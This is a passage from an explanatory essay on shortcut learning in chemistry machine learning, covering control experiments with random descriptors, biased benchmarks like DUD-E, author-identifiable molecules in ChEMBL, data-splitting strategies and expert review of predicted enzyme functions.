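Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), trained the same algorithm on random numbers that identified each compound but contained no chemical information. According to the magazine Chemistry World, this control model predicted yields almost as well as the original.

It could do so because the data form a full grid. The 4,140 reactions combine only 45 compounds, and each additive appears in 180 reactions. A random split puts about 126 of these in the training set and 54 in the test set. From the 126, the forest can learn that an additive lowers yields by, say, 20 points, and apply this to the other 54. This only requires telling the additives apart, and random numbers identify them as well as measured properties do.

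Suppose halide 1 yields 60 per cent with additive A and 40 per cent with additive B, and halide 2 yields 30 per cent with additive A. Anyone can guess about 10 per cent for halide 2 with additive B without knowing what the compounds are. A random held-out test on a grid consists of filling in missing cells like this one, so it requires no knowledge of chemistry. The predictions could still help a chemist who has run part of a grid and wants to skip the rest.

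In UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), Keiser explains that chemical features may well affect reaction outcomes, but that the control showed the original study had failed to prove it. He and Chuang recommend such controls more generally in *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* (2018), as the machine-learning counterpart of laboratory control experiments.

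### Predicting the effect of a new additive

The original team's *Response to Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning"* (Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, 2018) reported that the model with chemical descriptors significantly outperformed the random-number models in out-of-sample predictions, which are for compounds absent from the training data. This is a better test because a new additive's random number has no connection with its behaviour, so the forest's prediction will be based on whichever known additives happen to have similar numbers. With chemical descriptors, the prediction can be based on known additives with similar properties.

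Ahneman and colleagues had already run a test of this kind in the 2018 study. They trained the forest on 15 additives and predicted the results for 8 others, with an error of 11.3 points and an R² of 0.83. That R² is hard to interpret by itself because the forest had seen every halide, ligand and base. A control model might also do well by using these and treating every new additive as average. Jesús Estrada told Chemistry World that a fair test needs compounds with more extreme effects, because random-number models can't predict those. This is true, but a test using only extreme additives would exaggerate the benefit of the descriptors in ordinary use.

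Three years later, the same laboratory measured how much chemical descriptors improved predictions. Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning*, credit the exchange with Chuang and Keiser for their change of method. They left out each of 22 additives in turn, trained on the others, and predicted the 180 reactions that used the missing one. Their baselines were a forest trained on random numbers and a simple average of the training reactions with the same halide, ligand and base. Only the forest trained on chemical descriptors did significantly better than both. It improved on the random-number forest by 2 to 6 per cent, which Żurański and colleagues consider too little to make it more useful for prediction. Its error ranged from 5 to 25 points, depending on the additive.

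They repeated the test on a grid of 740 reactions that replace an alcohol group with fluorine, leaving out one of 37 alcohols at a time. The nine models, including both baselines, performed about equally well. Alcohols vary far more than isoxazoles, so 37 examples may be too few for a model to learn how an alcohol's structure affects the yield.

Chuang and Keiser were therefore right that the R² of 0.92 was no evidence that the model had learned chemistry. The descriptors did contain a little information that applies to new additives, as the original team claimed.

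### Using the descriptors to find a mechanism

To find out which descriptors mattered, Ahneman and colleagues shuffled the values of one descriptor at a time, retrained the forest and measured how much the error grew. Four of the top five described the additive, which suggested that additives that readily accept electrons lower the yield. One of the four was the additive's C-3 NMR shift, a magnetic measurement that reflects the surroundings of one carbon atom. They guessed that some additives react with the palladium themselves, and then mixed a palladium compound with each of the two test additives that had the smallest and largest C-3 shifts. The additive with the largest shift formed a new palladium compound within an hour, while the one with the smallest did not react.

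Żurański and colleagues extended this explanation. In their model, yields rose sharply for additives with C-3 shifts above 150 parts per million. Most additives below that value have a hydrogen atom at C-3, so they proposed that palladium helps these additives rearrange into a different molecule that stops the reaction. A compound that such a rearrangement would produce did severely inhibit the reaction. They could not establish whether this compound causes all the inhibition or the palladium–isoxazole compound also contributes.

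The evidence for these side reactions comes from laboratory experiments, so it does not depend on the forest's test score. This matches Duede's account of models that only direct attention. Ahneman and colleagues acknowledge that chemists could have reached the same hypothesis by other means.

In the 2021 analysis, randomising all the additive's descriptors made predictions clearly worse, but randomising those of the halide, ligand or base did not. Only additives were missing from the training data, so random numbers were still enough to identify every halide, ligand and base. The result therefore doesn't show that the chemistry of those three is unimportant. To test the halide descriptors, researchers would have to leave some halides out of the training data.

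### The same descriptors under two tests

How researchers split the data can reverse a control's result. Zahrt, Henle and Denmark (2020), in *Cautionary Guidelines for Machine Learning Studies with Combinatorial Datasets*, used a grid of 1,075 reactions that combined 43 catalysts, 5 imines and 5 thiols. They predicted how strongly each reaction favoured one of two mirror-image products. Three of their models used different kinds of chemical descriptor. One control used random numbers instead, and another used only a record of which compounds were present. Each model learned from 384 reactions and predicted the other 691.

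When Zahrt and colleagues chose the 384 training reactions at random, none of the three kinds of chemical descriptor did significantly better than random numbers. They then trained on reactions involving only 24 catalysts and 16 pairs of starting materials, so that every test reaction had a new catalyst or a new pair. All three kinds of descriptor then did significantly better than both controls. The descriptors contained useful chemical information that the random split could not reveal.

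The controls still predicted some of these test reactions well, because many contained a catalyst or starting material from the training data. When the catalyst, imine and thiol were all new, the controls failed completely, while the models with chemical descriptors were more accurate. Zahrt and colleagues recommend including such reactions in every test and repeating the test with several splits of the data, in case one set of test compounds is easy to predict.

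Newer models have improved on the 2018 score for random splits. *Prediction of chemical reaction yields with large-scale multi-view pre-training* compares four neural networks on the Buchwald–Hartwig data, with R² values from 0.95 to 0.97. The improvement does not extend to every new starting material. In the same comparison, R² ranges from 0.76 to 0.84 for aryl bromides kept out of training. For aryl chlorides, the errors range from 21 to 33 points, and one network, YieldBERT, has an R² of −0.43, which means its predictions are less accurate than always guessing the average yield. Another, UA-GNN, has the smallest error of the four on random splits but the largest on chlorides.

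### A correct product for the wrong reason

Kovács, McCorkindale and Lee (2021), in *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction*, studied the Molecular Transformer, a neural network that predicts the products of chemical reactions. It takes the starting materials and reagents as strings of text and outputs the product in the same notation. It was trained on reactions from US patents, and its top prediction is correct for about 90 per cent of held-out reactions.

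One such reaction is a Friedel–Crafts acylation, which attaches an acyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen, plus whatever else that carbon carries) to a benzene ring. If the ring already carries another group, that group largely determines whether the acyl group attaches next to it (the ortho position), one place further round (meta) or directly opposite (para). In the example Kovács and colleagues chose, the ring carries a fluorine atom, which favours the para position. The patent reports a 90 per cent yield of the para product, and the Molecular Transformer correctly predicts that product.

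To find out which parts of the input led to this answer, they took the difference between the network's probabilities for the correct product and for a plausible wrong one. They then divided this difference among the parts of the input with a method called integrated gradients. Part *i* receives

(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫₀¹ [∂*F*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub> at *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)] d*α*.

Here *x* is the input in numerical form, *F* is the network's output, and *x*′ is a baseline string of separator symbols with no chemical content. The calculation moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each part of the input. If the fluorine determined the prediction, it should receive more than an even share of the difference. It received very little, and the reagent received much more.

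An explanation method can be wrong, so Kovács and colleagues tested this one by replacing the molecule's fluorine with groups that direct the acyl group to the meta position. The network still predicted para, which showed that it had given the right answer for fluorine without learning the underlying rule. For one replacement, an amide group, the attribution correctly favoured meta, but not strongly enough to change the prediction.

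The test on altered molecules is less decisive because some of the network's wrong answers may concern reactions with no real product to predict. Groups that direct the reaction to the meta position usually make the ring less reactive, and strongly deactivated rings often do not react this way at all. The patent data include only successful reactions, so the network was not trained on any that fail.

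The training data provide an explanation that doesn't depend on these molecules. Para products are so common in the patents that always answering "para" would be right for 98 per cent of these training reactions. Kovács and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance by generating their own training sets from templates.

| Training set | Para reactions | Meta reactions | Result on a test set with equal numbers of each |
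|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3,100 | 3,100 | Predicts both equally often |
| Biased | 2,790 | 310 | Favours para, less so with longer training |
| Severely biased | 3,000 | 30 | Never learns to predict meta |

The same kind of network could evidently learn to predict both products given enough examples of each. But the severely biased set had both a smaller share of meta examples and fewer of them in total, and it included only 3 of the 10 meta-directing starting materials. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the imbalance from the effect of having only 30 examples.

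The network's prediction for an epoxidation, which adds an oxygen atom across a double bond, passed this kind of examination. The network correctly identified the more reactive of two double bonds, and the attributions highlighted the two methyl groups that make it more reactive. It also correctly predicted two further examples from the literature. Its prediction for a Diels–Alder reaction, which joins two molecules into a six-membered ring, was plainly wrong. Kovács and colleagues looked for the training reactions that the network represented most similarly. The closest was an erroneous entry, and the next two belonged to another type of reaction. A search of the dataset found only seven Diels–Alder reactions.

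### Near-copies in the test set

A network that had not learned such a basic rule could still reach 90 per cent partly because many test reactions closely resembled training reactions. Chemists often make a series of molecules by varying small groups around a common core, and a random split scatters such a series across both sets. Kovács and colleagues measured the overlap with the Tanimoto similarity, which compares lists of structural fragments:

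similarity = fragments that both molecules contain / fragments that at least one contains.

After a random split into halves, 78 per cent of test reactions had a product whose similarity to some training product was above 0.5. The researchers then built stricter splits by moving every test reaction into the training set if its product was too similar to a training product. They retrained the Molecular Transformer and WLDN5, a network that represents molecules as atoms connected by bonds, not as text.

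| Split | Molecular Transformer | WLDN5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| No product similarity of 0.6 or more | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| No product similarity of 0.4 or more | 74.6% | 69.3% |

Both networks lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy, so the problem lies in the data rather than in one network's design. The drop may overstate the effect of near-copies, because the stricter test sets contain more kinds of reaction (about 4,900 templates compared with 3,000), including rarer ones. The Molecular Transformer still predicts three-quarters of the products correctly on the strictest split, far more than it could by copying near-identical examples. *Mechanism-Aware Deep Learning for Polar Reaction Prediction* (2025) still described training on patents as the predominant approach.

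### Drug binding without the protein

A drug usually works by fitting into a pocket on a protein and forming weak bonds with the atoms around it. Researchers who screen large libraries of molecules want a model that ranks the molecules that bind above those that don't. A common benchmark is DUD-E, which covers 102 proteins. It has 22,886 "actives", molecules found to bind in experiments, and over a million decoys, which resemble the actives in physical properties such as size but differ in structure.

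Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained neural networks to separate the actives from the decoys. Before training, they used docking software to place each molecule in the pocket, then divided the space around it into a grid of 48 × 48 × 48 cells. Each cell recorded the amount of each of 16 types of protein atom and 19 types of drug atom inside it. For each protein, they trained the network on half of the actives and 500 decoys, and tested it on the other actives and 500 more decoys.

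The networks trained with the protein had an average AUC of 0.98. Chen and colleagues then trained control models in which a single dummy atom replaced the entire protein. These also averaged 0.98, and the two AUCs for the same protein differed by 0.001 on average. This didn't show whether the original networks used the protein, so the researchers also removed it from those networks' test inputs. The average stayed at 0.98, and the largest change for any protein was 0.027. The scores for individual molecules barely changed either. The original networks therefore made almost no use of the protein's structure, even though they had trained with it.

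The networks might legitimately not need the protein, because each network dealt with only one, which occupied the same position in every example. A constant input can't help separate actives from decoys, and a network could learn where the pocket's walls are from the positions of the molecules that fit. The docking software had also used the protein to choose those positions, so some information about it remained even in the control. Researchers can remove this too by using only a molecule's two-dimensional structure. Chen and colleagues did so with a simple classifier that labels each molecule by a majority vote of the most similar training molecules.

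They also trained networks on some proteins and tested them on others, and replaced the usual decoys with molecules known to bind to other proteins. Based on all the tests, they attribute the high scores to two biases in the benchmark. Analogue bias arises because molecules that bind to the same protein, or to related proteins, tend to be chemically similar. A network can therefore recognise molecules that resemble the actives it was trained on, even when it is tested on a different protein, if the two proteins are related. Decoy bias arises because the benchmark's creators chose decoys by fixed criteria, which can leave patterns that distinguish decoys from actives.

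Analogue bias can still help a chemist who wants more molecules like the known ones, but it doesn't help one who needs a new kind of drug or is working on a protein with no known binders. Chen and colleagues also tested deep-learning models trained on PDBbind, a different collection of protein–drug data. On DUD-E, these models did no better than AutoDock Vina, an ordinary docking program.

*Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* (2021) presents a network that designs decoys whose properties match those of the actives more closely than DUD-E's decoys do. On average, the new decoys were about as structurally similar to the actives as DUD-E's (scores of 0.26 and 0.25), so they should be no more likely to bind by accident. Better decoys reduce decoy bias but can't remove analogue bias, which comes from the actives.

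The 2022 review *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* repeats others' advice to test models given only the drug and models given only the protein. A protein-only model can score well if some proteins in the data have mostly strong binders and others mostly weak ones.

### Changing the binding pocket

In *ISAAC*, Tarantino, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed some of a protein's amino acids, rather than removing the whole protein, to check whether models respond to the pocket where the drug binds. They audited three networks that read a drug as text and a protein as a sequence of amino acids, using data from Davis, a benchmark for drugs that block enzymes called kinases. For 208 kinases, the researchers could locate every known pocket amino acid in the sequence. They compared how far the prediction moved when they changed some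 of these amino acids with how far it moved when they changed the same number elsewhere in the protein. Some changes masked the amino acids completely, and others substituted chemically similar ones.

For each drug–protein pair, they took the median change in the network's output for each location. Their "reasoning score" is

|pocket median| / (|pocket median| + |median elsewhere|).

If changes in the pocket move the output by a median of 0.3 and changes elsewhere by 0.2, the score is 0.6. A score of 0.5 means the network responds equally to both.

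| Network | AUC | Reasoning score | Masking only | Substitution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.414 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.441 | 0.427 | 0.448 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.521 | 0.440 | 0.586 |

DeepDTA had the highest AUC but was less sensitive to the pocket than TAPB, so a higher AUC did not mean that a network relied more on the binding site. Tarantino and colleagues link TAPB's result to its mechanism for weighting parts of the protein. But TAPB scored above 0.5 only when the researchers substituted amino acids. When they masked amino acids instead, it too responded more to changes outside the pocket.

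A score below 0.5 doesn't prove that a network relies on irrelevant parts of the protein. As Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge, the pocket amino acids were mostly next to one another in the sequence, while those chosen elsewhere were scattered. DeepDTA and DeepConvDTI scan the sequence through short overlapping windows. If the windows are eight amino acids long, changing ten neighbours affects 17 windows, but changing ten widely separated amino acids affects 80. That alone could make scattered changes change the output more. A fairer comparison would use equally compact stretches outside the pocket.

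The AUCs also come from a random split, here of drug–protein pairs. The audited test data contain about 15 pairs per kinase, which implies roughly 50 more for the same kinase in the training set. A network could therefore score well partly by learning which kinases bind many drugs and which drugs bind many kinases, without learning anything about pockets. A control model given only an arbitrary label for each drug and kinase, like Chuang and Keiser's barcodes, would show how high an AUC can get this way.

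## Property predictions that may depend on who published the data

When the relevant information is in an input that researchers can take away, they can check a model by removing that input, as with the protein in a binding model, or by replacing it with random numbers, as with a compound's properties. This is harder when the same input also contains the cue for a shortcut. A molecule's structure determines how it behaves but can also reveal who made it, and researchers can't remove the signs of its maker without changing the rest of the structure.

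A group of chemists may spend years on one protein, making variations on a few core structures with the reactions they know best. Suppose laboratory A works on protein P, and 60 per cent of the molecules it tests on P are active. Laboratory B works on another protein and tests its molecules on P only to check that they don't affect it, so just 5 per cent are active. A model that can identify laboratory A's molecules can predict that all of them are active on P and be right 60 per cent of the time, without having learned what makes a molecule bind to P. A model can also use dates. If a type of solar cell improves every year, the model can predict that a cell is efficient by identifying its recipe as recent.

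### Guessing the author from the molecule

Blevins and Quigley (2025) tested this suspicion in two stages in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*. They recall a meeting where an experienced chemist glanced at a panel of compounds and said that Stuart Schreiber, a well-known chemist, had made one of them. They wanted to know whether a model could also identify who made a compound.

The researchers used data from ChEMBL, a public database of how strongly molecules act on proteins, compiled largely from published papers. They linked each molecule to everyone listed as an author on the paper that reported it, and kept the 1,815 authors with more than 600 molecules and more than 30 publications. An author is a rough stand-in for a research group, because ChEMBL does not record who designed which molecule, and some authors are biologists who made none of them.

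Blevins and Quigley described each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 zeros and ones that records which small arrangements of atoms the molecule contains. They then trained a classifier by gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. For every molecule, the classifier outputs 1,815 probabilities, one per author. To keep near-copies out of the test, Blevins and Quigley made sure no test molecule shared a scaffold (its rings and the links between them) with a training molecule.

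The classifier's first choice was one of the paper's authors for 27 per cent of the test molecules, and one of its first five choices was correct for 60 per cent. Guessing from how often each author appears would put a correct name in the first five only 0.15 per cent of the time. Some authors were nearly impossible to identify. The easiest was Carrie Haskell-Luevano, whom the classifier picked first for 75.5 per cent of her held-out molecules. Many of these molecules are large rings built from unusual amino acids that are rare elsewhere in ChEMBL.

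Tanimoto similarity, the standard measure of chemical similarity, barely reflects these styles. In the comparison that Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat* discusses, two molecules by the same author are only slightly more similar by this measure than two by different authors. Splits that prevent similar molecules from appearing in both the training and test sets, like those Kovács and colleagues used for reactions, may therefore leave much of the author signal in place.

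### From the author to the activity

In the second stage, Blevins and Quigley trained a model to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. The model received only the 1,815 author probabilities and a code identifying the protein. They counted a molecule as active if a concentration of one micromolar or less produced a standard effect. About a quarter of the molecule–protein pairs met this threshold. A typical split had about 300,000 pairs for training and 80,000 for validation, again with no scaffolds shared between the two sets.

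They scored the models by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the jet taggers' AUC. In this case, AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen active pair above a randomly chosen inactive one. Average precision is the share of selected pairs that are active, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. Random scores would give an average precision of about 0.25, because about a quarter of the pairs are active.

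| Inputs | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random scores) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Molecular weight and protein | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Inferred authors and protein | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint and protein | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Inferred authors, fingerprint and protein | 0.658 | 0.415 |

The author model's AUROC was almost as high as that of the model that received the fingerprint. Its average precision improved on random scores by about five-sixths as much as the fingerprint model's did. The results varied a lot between the five random splits, with standard deviations of about 0.065 for AUROC and 0.11 for average precision, so the experiment can't show whether either model is slightly better.

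Both models were weak. The fingerprint model's score of 0.656 means that it put about one pair in three in the wrong order. Blevins and Quigley deliberately chose a simple model to probe the data, and a better structure-based model might widen the gap. The author model's score may also be inflated. The researchers trained the author classifier once but drew new splits for the activity models, so the classifier had probably been trained on many of the validation molecules. It would then predict their authors more accurately than it would for a new molecule.

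Blevins and Quigley founded Leash Bio, a company that measures binding in its own laboratory, trains models on the results, and is looking for partners and funding. A finding that public data are unreliable favours the company's approach. Blevins and Quigley have published their code and processed data, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

### Five collections of materials data

The same problem could affect any field that builds its datasets from published papers. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) looked for it in materials science by training three models on each of five datasets. The direct model predicts a property from chemical descriptors in the usual way. The metadata model uses the same descriptors to predict who published the material, in which journal and year. The proxy model predicts the property from the metadata model's guesses alone.

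Two of the datasets concern metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals in which carbon-based molecules link metal atoms. Chemists need to know how much heat a framework can take and whether it collapses when they remove the solvent left over from making it. The other three cover battery materials, light-emitting molecules for displays, and solar cells that use perovskite crystals to absorb light.

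| Property | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Framework in the top 10 per cent for heat stability | 3,131 | Accuracy 0.901 for proxy, 0.923 for direct |
| Solar cell in the top 10 per cent for efficiency | 4,753 | Accuracy 0.900 for proxy, 0.899 for direct |
| Framework survives solvent removal | 2,179 | Accuracy 0.655 for proxy, higher for direct |
| Wavelength of emitted light | 2,119 | Proxy's error between direct model's and baseline's |
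| Battery capacity | 33,701 | Proxy no better than always predicting the average |

The metadata models did better than chance on all five datasets. For the light-emitting molecules, Jablonka reports 55 per cent accuracy in identifying authors from among the 1,000 most prolific. The battery result shows that a proxy model can fail. It could mean that capacity has little to do with who publishes it, or only that authors are too hard to infer in that dataset, where the metadata model identified them less well.

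Jablonka split the entries at random into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, so closely related materials from one paper can appear in both the training and test data, as similar reactions did in the patent data. The model may therefore identify the author partly by identifying the paper.

### The majority answer

The two results near 0.90 look like the strongest evidence in the study, but accuracy is misleading here, as it was for rare lenses. A program that always answered "no" would be right 90 per cent of the time. Jablonka compares his models with a baseline that guesses at random and answers "yes" 10 per cent of the time. It is right when the guess and the truth are both "no" or both "yes", so its expected accuracy is

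0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A proxy model with an accuracy of 0.90 only matches the constant answer, though it scores much higher than this baseline. For solar cells, the direct model doesn't beat the constant answer either. The near-identical accuracies of 0.900 and 0.899 are therefore no evidence that the proxy has captured what the direct model learned, because neither accuracy shows that the model learned anything. For heat stability, the direct model gets about 72 more of the 3,131 frameworks right than the constant answer would, and the proxy gets about 3 more.

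A model can have an accuracy of 0.90 and still have learned something. Suppose a model has to find the top 100 of 1,000 materials. It selects 60, and 30 of them are correct. It makes 30 wrong selections and misses 70 top materials, so it has 100 errors and an accuracy of 0.90. But half of its selections are right, five times the rate of random picks. A "yes" improves accuracy only when it is more likely than not to be correct, so a model that is fairly good at finding rare materials can score no higher than one that always answers "no".

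In an appendix, Jablonka compares the models on several metrics that avoid this problem. For heat stability, he writes that the effect is "smaller — or not even there" on these metrics, and the same holds when the models predict the temperature itself. For solar cells, the size of the effect also depends on the metric. For solvent removal, however, the proxy beats the random baseline on every metric he tried and comes close to the direct model on some, such as precision. The wavelength result doesn't depend on the baseline for rare categories, because its models predict a number and are compared with the average wavelength.

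The study therefore supports a moderate effect for solvent removal and emission wavelength, but the effect is much less certain for the two tasks with the most striking accuracies. Jablonka warns that beating a naive baseline does not show that a model has learned chemistry. Including a baseline that always answers "no" would have strengthened this warning, because the direct solar-cell model does not beat it.

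### What a successful proxy model shows

A proxy model is a kind of control model, so its success shows that a shortcut is possible with the data but doesn't establish that the direct model uses it.

A further difficulty is that the metadata in both studies are inferred from the structure. If *x* is a molecule's structure, *a*(*x*) the inferred authors and *g* the model that predicts the property from them, then the proxy predicts *g*(*a*(*x*)), which is also a function of the structure. The inferred authors can therefore carry real chemical information. For example, the framework UiO-66 is named after the University of Oslo and owes much of its stability to the strong bonds between zirconium and oxygen. A metadata model might identify the Oslo group by the zirconium. The proxy would then correctly predict high stability for "Oslo", because the zirconium that identified the group also helps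 make the framework stable.

Blevins and Quigley measured how much structure remains in their author probabilities by training simple classifiers to recover individual entries of a molecule's fingerprint from the 1,815 probabilities. The median AUROC was about 0.9. They reasonably read this as evidence that style and structure are tightly entangled in public data. But the result also undermines their description of the second model as one that "never sees molecular structure at all", because that model receives a compressed version of the structure. They also found that adding the author probabilities to the fingerprint hardly improves the score, but little follows from this, since nearly everything in those probabilities comes from the fingerprint.

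A control experiment could show how much authorship itself contributes. Researchers would sort the molecules by structure into 1,815 groups, ignoring who published them, and train the first classifier to predict the group. If the group probabilities predicted activity as well as the author probabilities do, compressing the structure would be enough to explain the result. Clearly worse predictions would mean that information about the authors matters too.

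For the light-emitting molecules, Jablonka also gave the model the recorded metadata instead of inferring it, and the results differed little from those with inferred metadata. A list of names doesn't describe a molecule's structure, so this is better evidence that knowing who published a material helps predict its properties. The names may still work by identifying a family of similar molecules from one paper.

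Whether this matters depends on what the model is for. Owl Posting points out that a model that recognises familiar series may work well for a team making a close relative of an existing drug. Jablonka likewise distinguishes a model's usefulness on similar data from its value as evidence of chemical understanding. A chemist who wants a kind of molecule that no laboratory in the data would have made needs a model whose accuracy doesn't depend on recognising laboratories.

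### Why experts would not notice

Suppose a chemist reviews the activity model's predictions one at a time. For one of Haskell-Luevano's large rings, the model correctly predicts activity against a melanocortin receptor, the type of protein her molecules target. The chemist would expect this result and has no reason to be suspicious. The same is true of the next hundred correct predictions, because the link between author and activity is visible only across the whole collection.

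An explanation method might not help. In the chest X-rays that Geirhos and colleagues describe, a highlighted metal token would have alerted a radiologist, because the token has nothing to do with pneumonia. A molecule has no separate marker like the token. If the method highlighted the large ring and its unusual amino acids, the chemist could reasonably conclude that the model had found the part that binds to the receptor. But the method could highlight the same atoms if the model used them only to recognise the laboratory.

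Wrong predictions would be more informative, especially if they clustered by laboratory. To notice the clustering, the chemist would need to know who made each molecule, look at many errors together and think of sorting them by author. The chemist couldn't do this when reviewing only a few predictions without their bibliographic records.

### Separating research groups and years

Researchers can test directly for dependence on authorship by putting all of a group's results in either the training set or the test set. The model then can't use what it learned about a group's habits to predict its other results. Blevins and Quigley recommend these author-disjoint splits but report no results from one, so it is unknown how far the fingerprint model's score would fall.

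Splitting a dataset by author is difficult because papers have several authors, and a paper belongs to one side only if all of them do. Suppose researchers held out 20 per cent of authors at random, and each paper had five authors drawn independently. About a third of the papers (0.8⁵) would have all their authors in the training set, almost none would have all of them in the test set, and the other two-thirds would have authors in both. Real authors often work with the same people, so fewer papers would be mixed, but researchers would still have to discard those papers or keep whole networks of co-authors together.

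Splitting by paper is easier. *A curated multi-endpoint drug-protein bioactivity dataset with construct-aware protein targets* (2026) recommends keeping all measurements from one article or patent on the same side of the training/test split. Several papers may report the same drug–protein pair, so researchers have to assign each measurement to a side before they average repeated results. Otherwise an average can combine measurements from both sides. Splitting by paper can still put papers from the same laboratory on both sides.

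Some collections identify the laboratory that made each measurement. *Can phenotypic activity be predicted without experimental readouts?* (2026) uses one of them, JUMP-CP, in which several laboratories tested the effects of compounds on cells. For its batch split, the paper assigns each compound to the laboratory that tested it most often, then tests models on compounds from laboratories absent from the training data. One part of the collection came from a single laboratory, so the paper could only split that part by plate, the tray in which the tests took place.

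Researchers can split data by year, training a model on older results and testing it on newer ones, which resembles how chemists would use it. This reveals different shortcuts from a split by group. A laboratory that worked on a protein in 2015 may still be working on it in 2020, so its style can appear in both the training and test data when they are split by year. Splitting by group lets a model use trends over time. In a case study on perovskite solar cells, FAIRmat, a German consortium for materials data, found that models trained on historical data do worse on modern compositions.

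A lower score on either kind of split is still ambiguous, because new groups and later years bring new chemistry, and models do worse on new chemistry whether or not they use authorship. In *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026), for example, three families of models were tested on tasks such as predicting which molecules act on malaria parasites. Their average area under the precision–recall curve, a measure close to average precision, fell by 0.11 to 0.12 when the data were split by structure instead of at random. A fair test for authorship would compare two test sets that are equally unlike the training molecules, one from familiar groups and one from new groups. Any extra drop for the new groups would then be evidence that the model relies on who made the molecules.

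Strict splits also leave less data for training. Leash Bio makes each molecule from three building blocks and keeps about 70 per cent of the blocks at each position for training. Only molecules made entirely from those blocks can go into the training set, which leaves 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about a third, of the data. A model trained on so much less data may score lower for that reason alone.

Metadata ablation takes less work. Researchers add or remove pieces of metadata and see how the proxy's score changes. Jablonka varied the number of authors and tried the proxy models with and without the journal and year, using automatically retrieved publication records. This identifies which metadata predict the property, but it tests the dataset and not the direct model, which never had any metadata to remove. Blevins and Quigley also mention adversarial debiasing, which here would mean training a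 model so that nobody can recover the author from its internal features. That could also remove chemical information, because removing every sign of the Oslo group might require removing information about zirconium.

### New measurements from another laboratory

Replication is the most expensive check, because other chemists have to make and measure new molecules or materials. It also tests more than any split of old data can, because the new laboratory can choose molecules that the published groups would not usually choose. Jablonka proposes organisations that produce varied data at the lowest cost per reproducible measurement, and rewards for people who find faults in published models and datasets.

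According to Owl Posting, Leash Bio tested Boltz-2, a leading model trained on public data, against its own model, Hermes. On a subset of public data, Boltz-2 scored 0.755 and Hermes 0.703. On Leash Bio's measurements, with molecules chosen to be unlike those in Boltz-2's training data, Boltz-2 scored 0.577 and Hermes 0.761. Boltz-2 may have scored lower because it relied on patterns in the published literature, but unfamiliar chemistry or a different way of measuring binding could also explain the drop. Hermes had trained on other data from the same laboratory, so its score on the public data is the better test of whether it works elsewhere.

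Models can also learn shortcuts from data without individual authors. In 2024, Leash Bio released binding results for 133 million molecules, assembled in bulk from building blocks and tested on three proteins, and invited the public to predict which molecules bind. The winning entry did no better than chance on molecules with new building blocks, new cores and new ways of joining them. No chemist had designed the molecules one by one, so authorship cannot be the only reason that models fail on new chemistry.

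## Expert review of 450 predicted enzyme functions

An expert who reviews predictions one at a time is unlikely to notice that a model recognises laboratories, but can spot other errors if they know enough about the system. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) examined 453 functions that a neural network had predicted for proteins of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and rejected 245 of them. The network had scored well on its held-out test, and its developers had confirmed all three of the predictions they tested in the laboratory.

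### From a protein sequence to four numbers

Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions in living things. Each is a chain of amino acids, and a gene determines their order. Biologists can read genes much faster than they can find out what the resulting proteins do. Even in *E. coli*, one of the most studied organisms, about a quarter of the proteins have no precisely known function.

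An Enzyme Commission (EC) number classifies an enzyme's reaction using four numbers, from general to specific. In 1.1.1.37, the first 1 stands for enzymes that transfer electrons, the next two numbers narrow down the chemistry, and the 37 identifies malate as the substrate, the molecule the enzyme acts on. The enzyme that carries out the same type of reaction on lactate is 1.1.1.27. Related enzymes often share the first three numbers and differ in the last.

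*Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presented DeepECtransformer, a program that predicts EC numbers from amino acid sequences alone. Its neural network gives a protein a score for each of 2,802 EC numbers and assigns every number whose score exceeds a threshold. If no score does, the program looks for a similar enzyme in UniProt, the main public database of proteins, and copies its EC number.

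Kim and colleagues applied the program to 1,569 *E. coli* proteins whose functions lack sufficient experimental evidence. It predicted EC numbers for 464 of them, including complete four-part numbers for 390. For 295 proteins, neither the group's earlier program nor UniProt's annotation had supplied a complete number.

### The developers' own checks

Kim and colleagues randomly split 22.5 million enzyme sequences from UniProt, using 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for setting thresholds and 10 per cent for testing. On about two million held-out test enzymes, the program had a precision of 97 per cent and a recall of 95 per cent. When every EC number counted equally, however rare, precision fell to 85 per cent and recall to 79 per cent. A standard program that searches for similar sequences had a precision of 98 per cent but a recall of only 59 per cent.

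This test is easier than the task in *E. coli* for two reasons. The training and test data contain about 8,000 sequences per EC number on average, so a typical test enzyme has many labelled relatives, much as a random split of patent reactions leaves near-copies in both sets. The *E. coli* proteins were also ones whose functions earlier methods and experiments had failed to determine.

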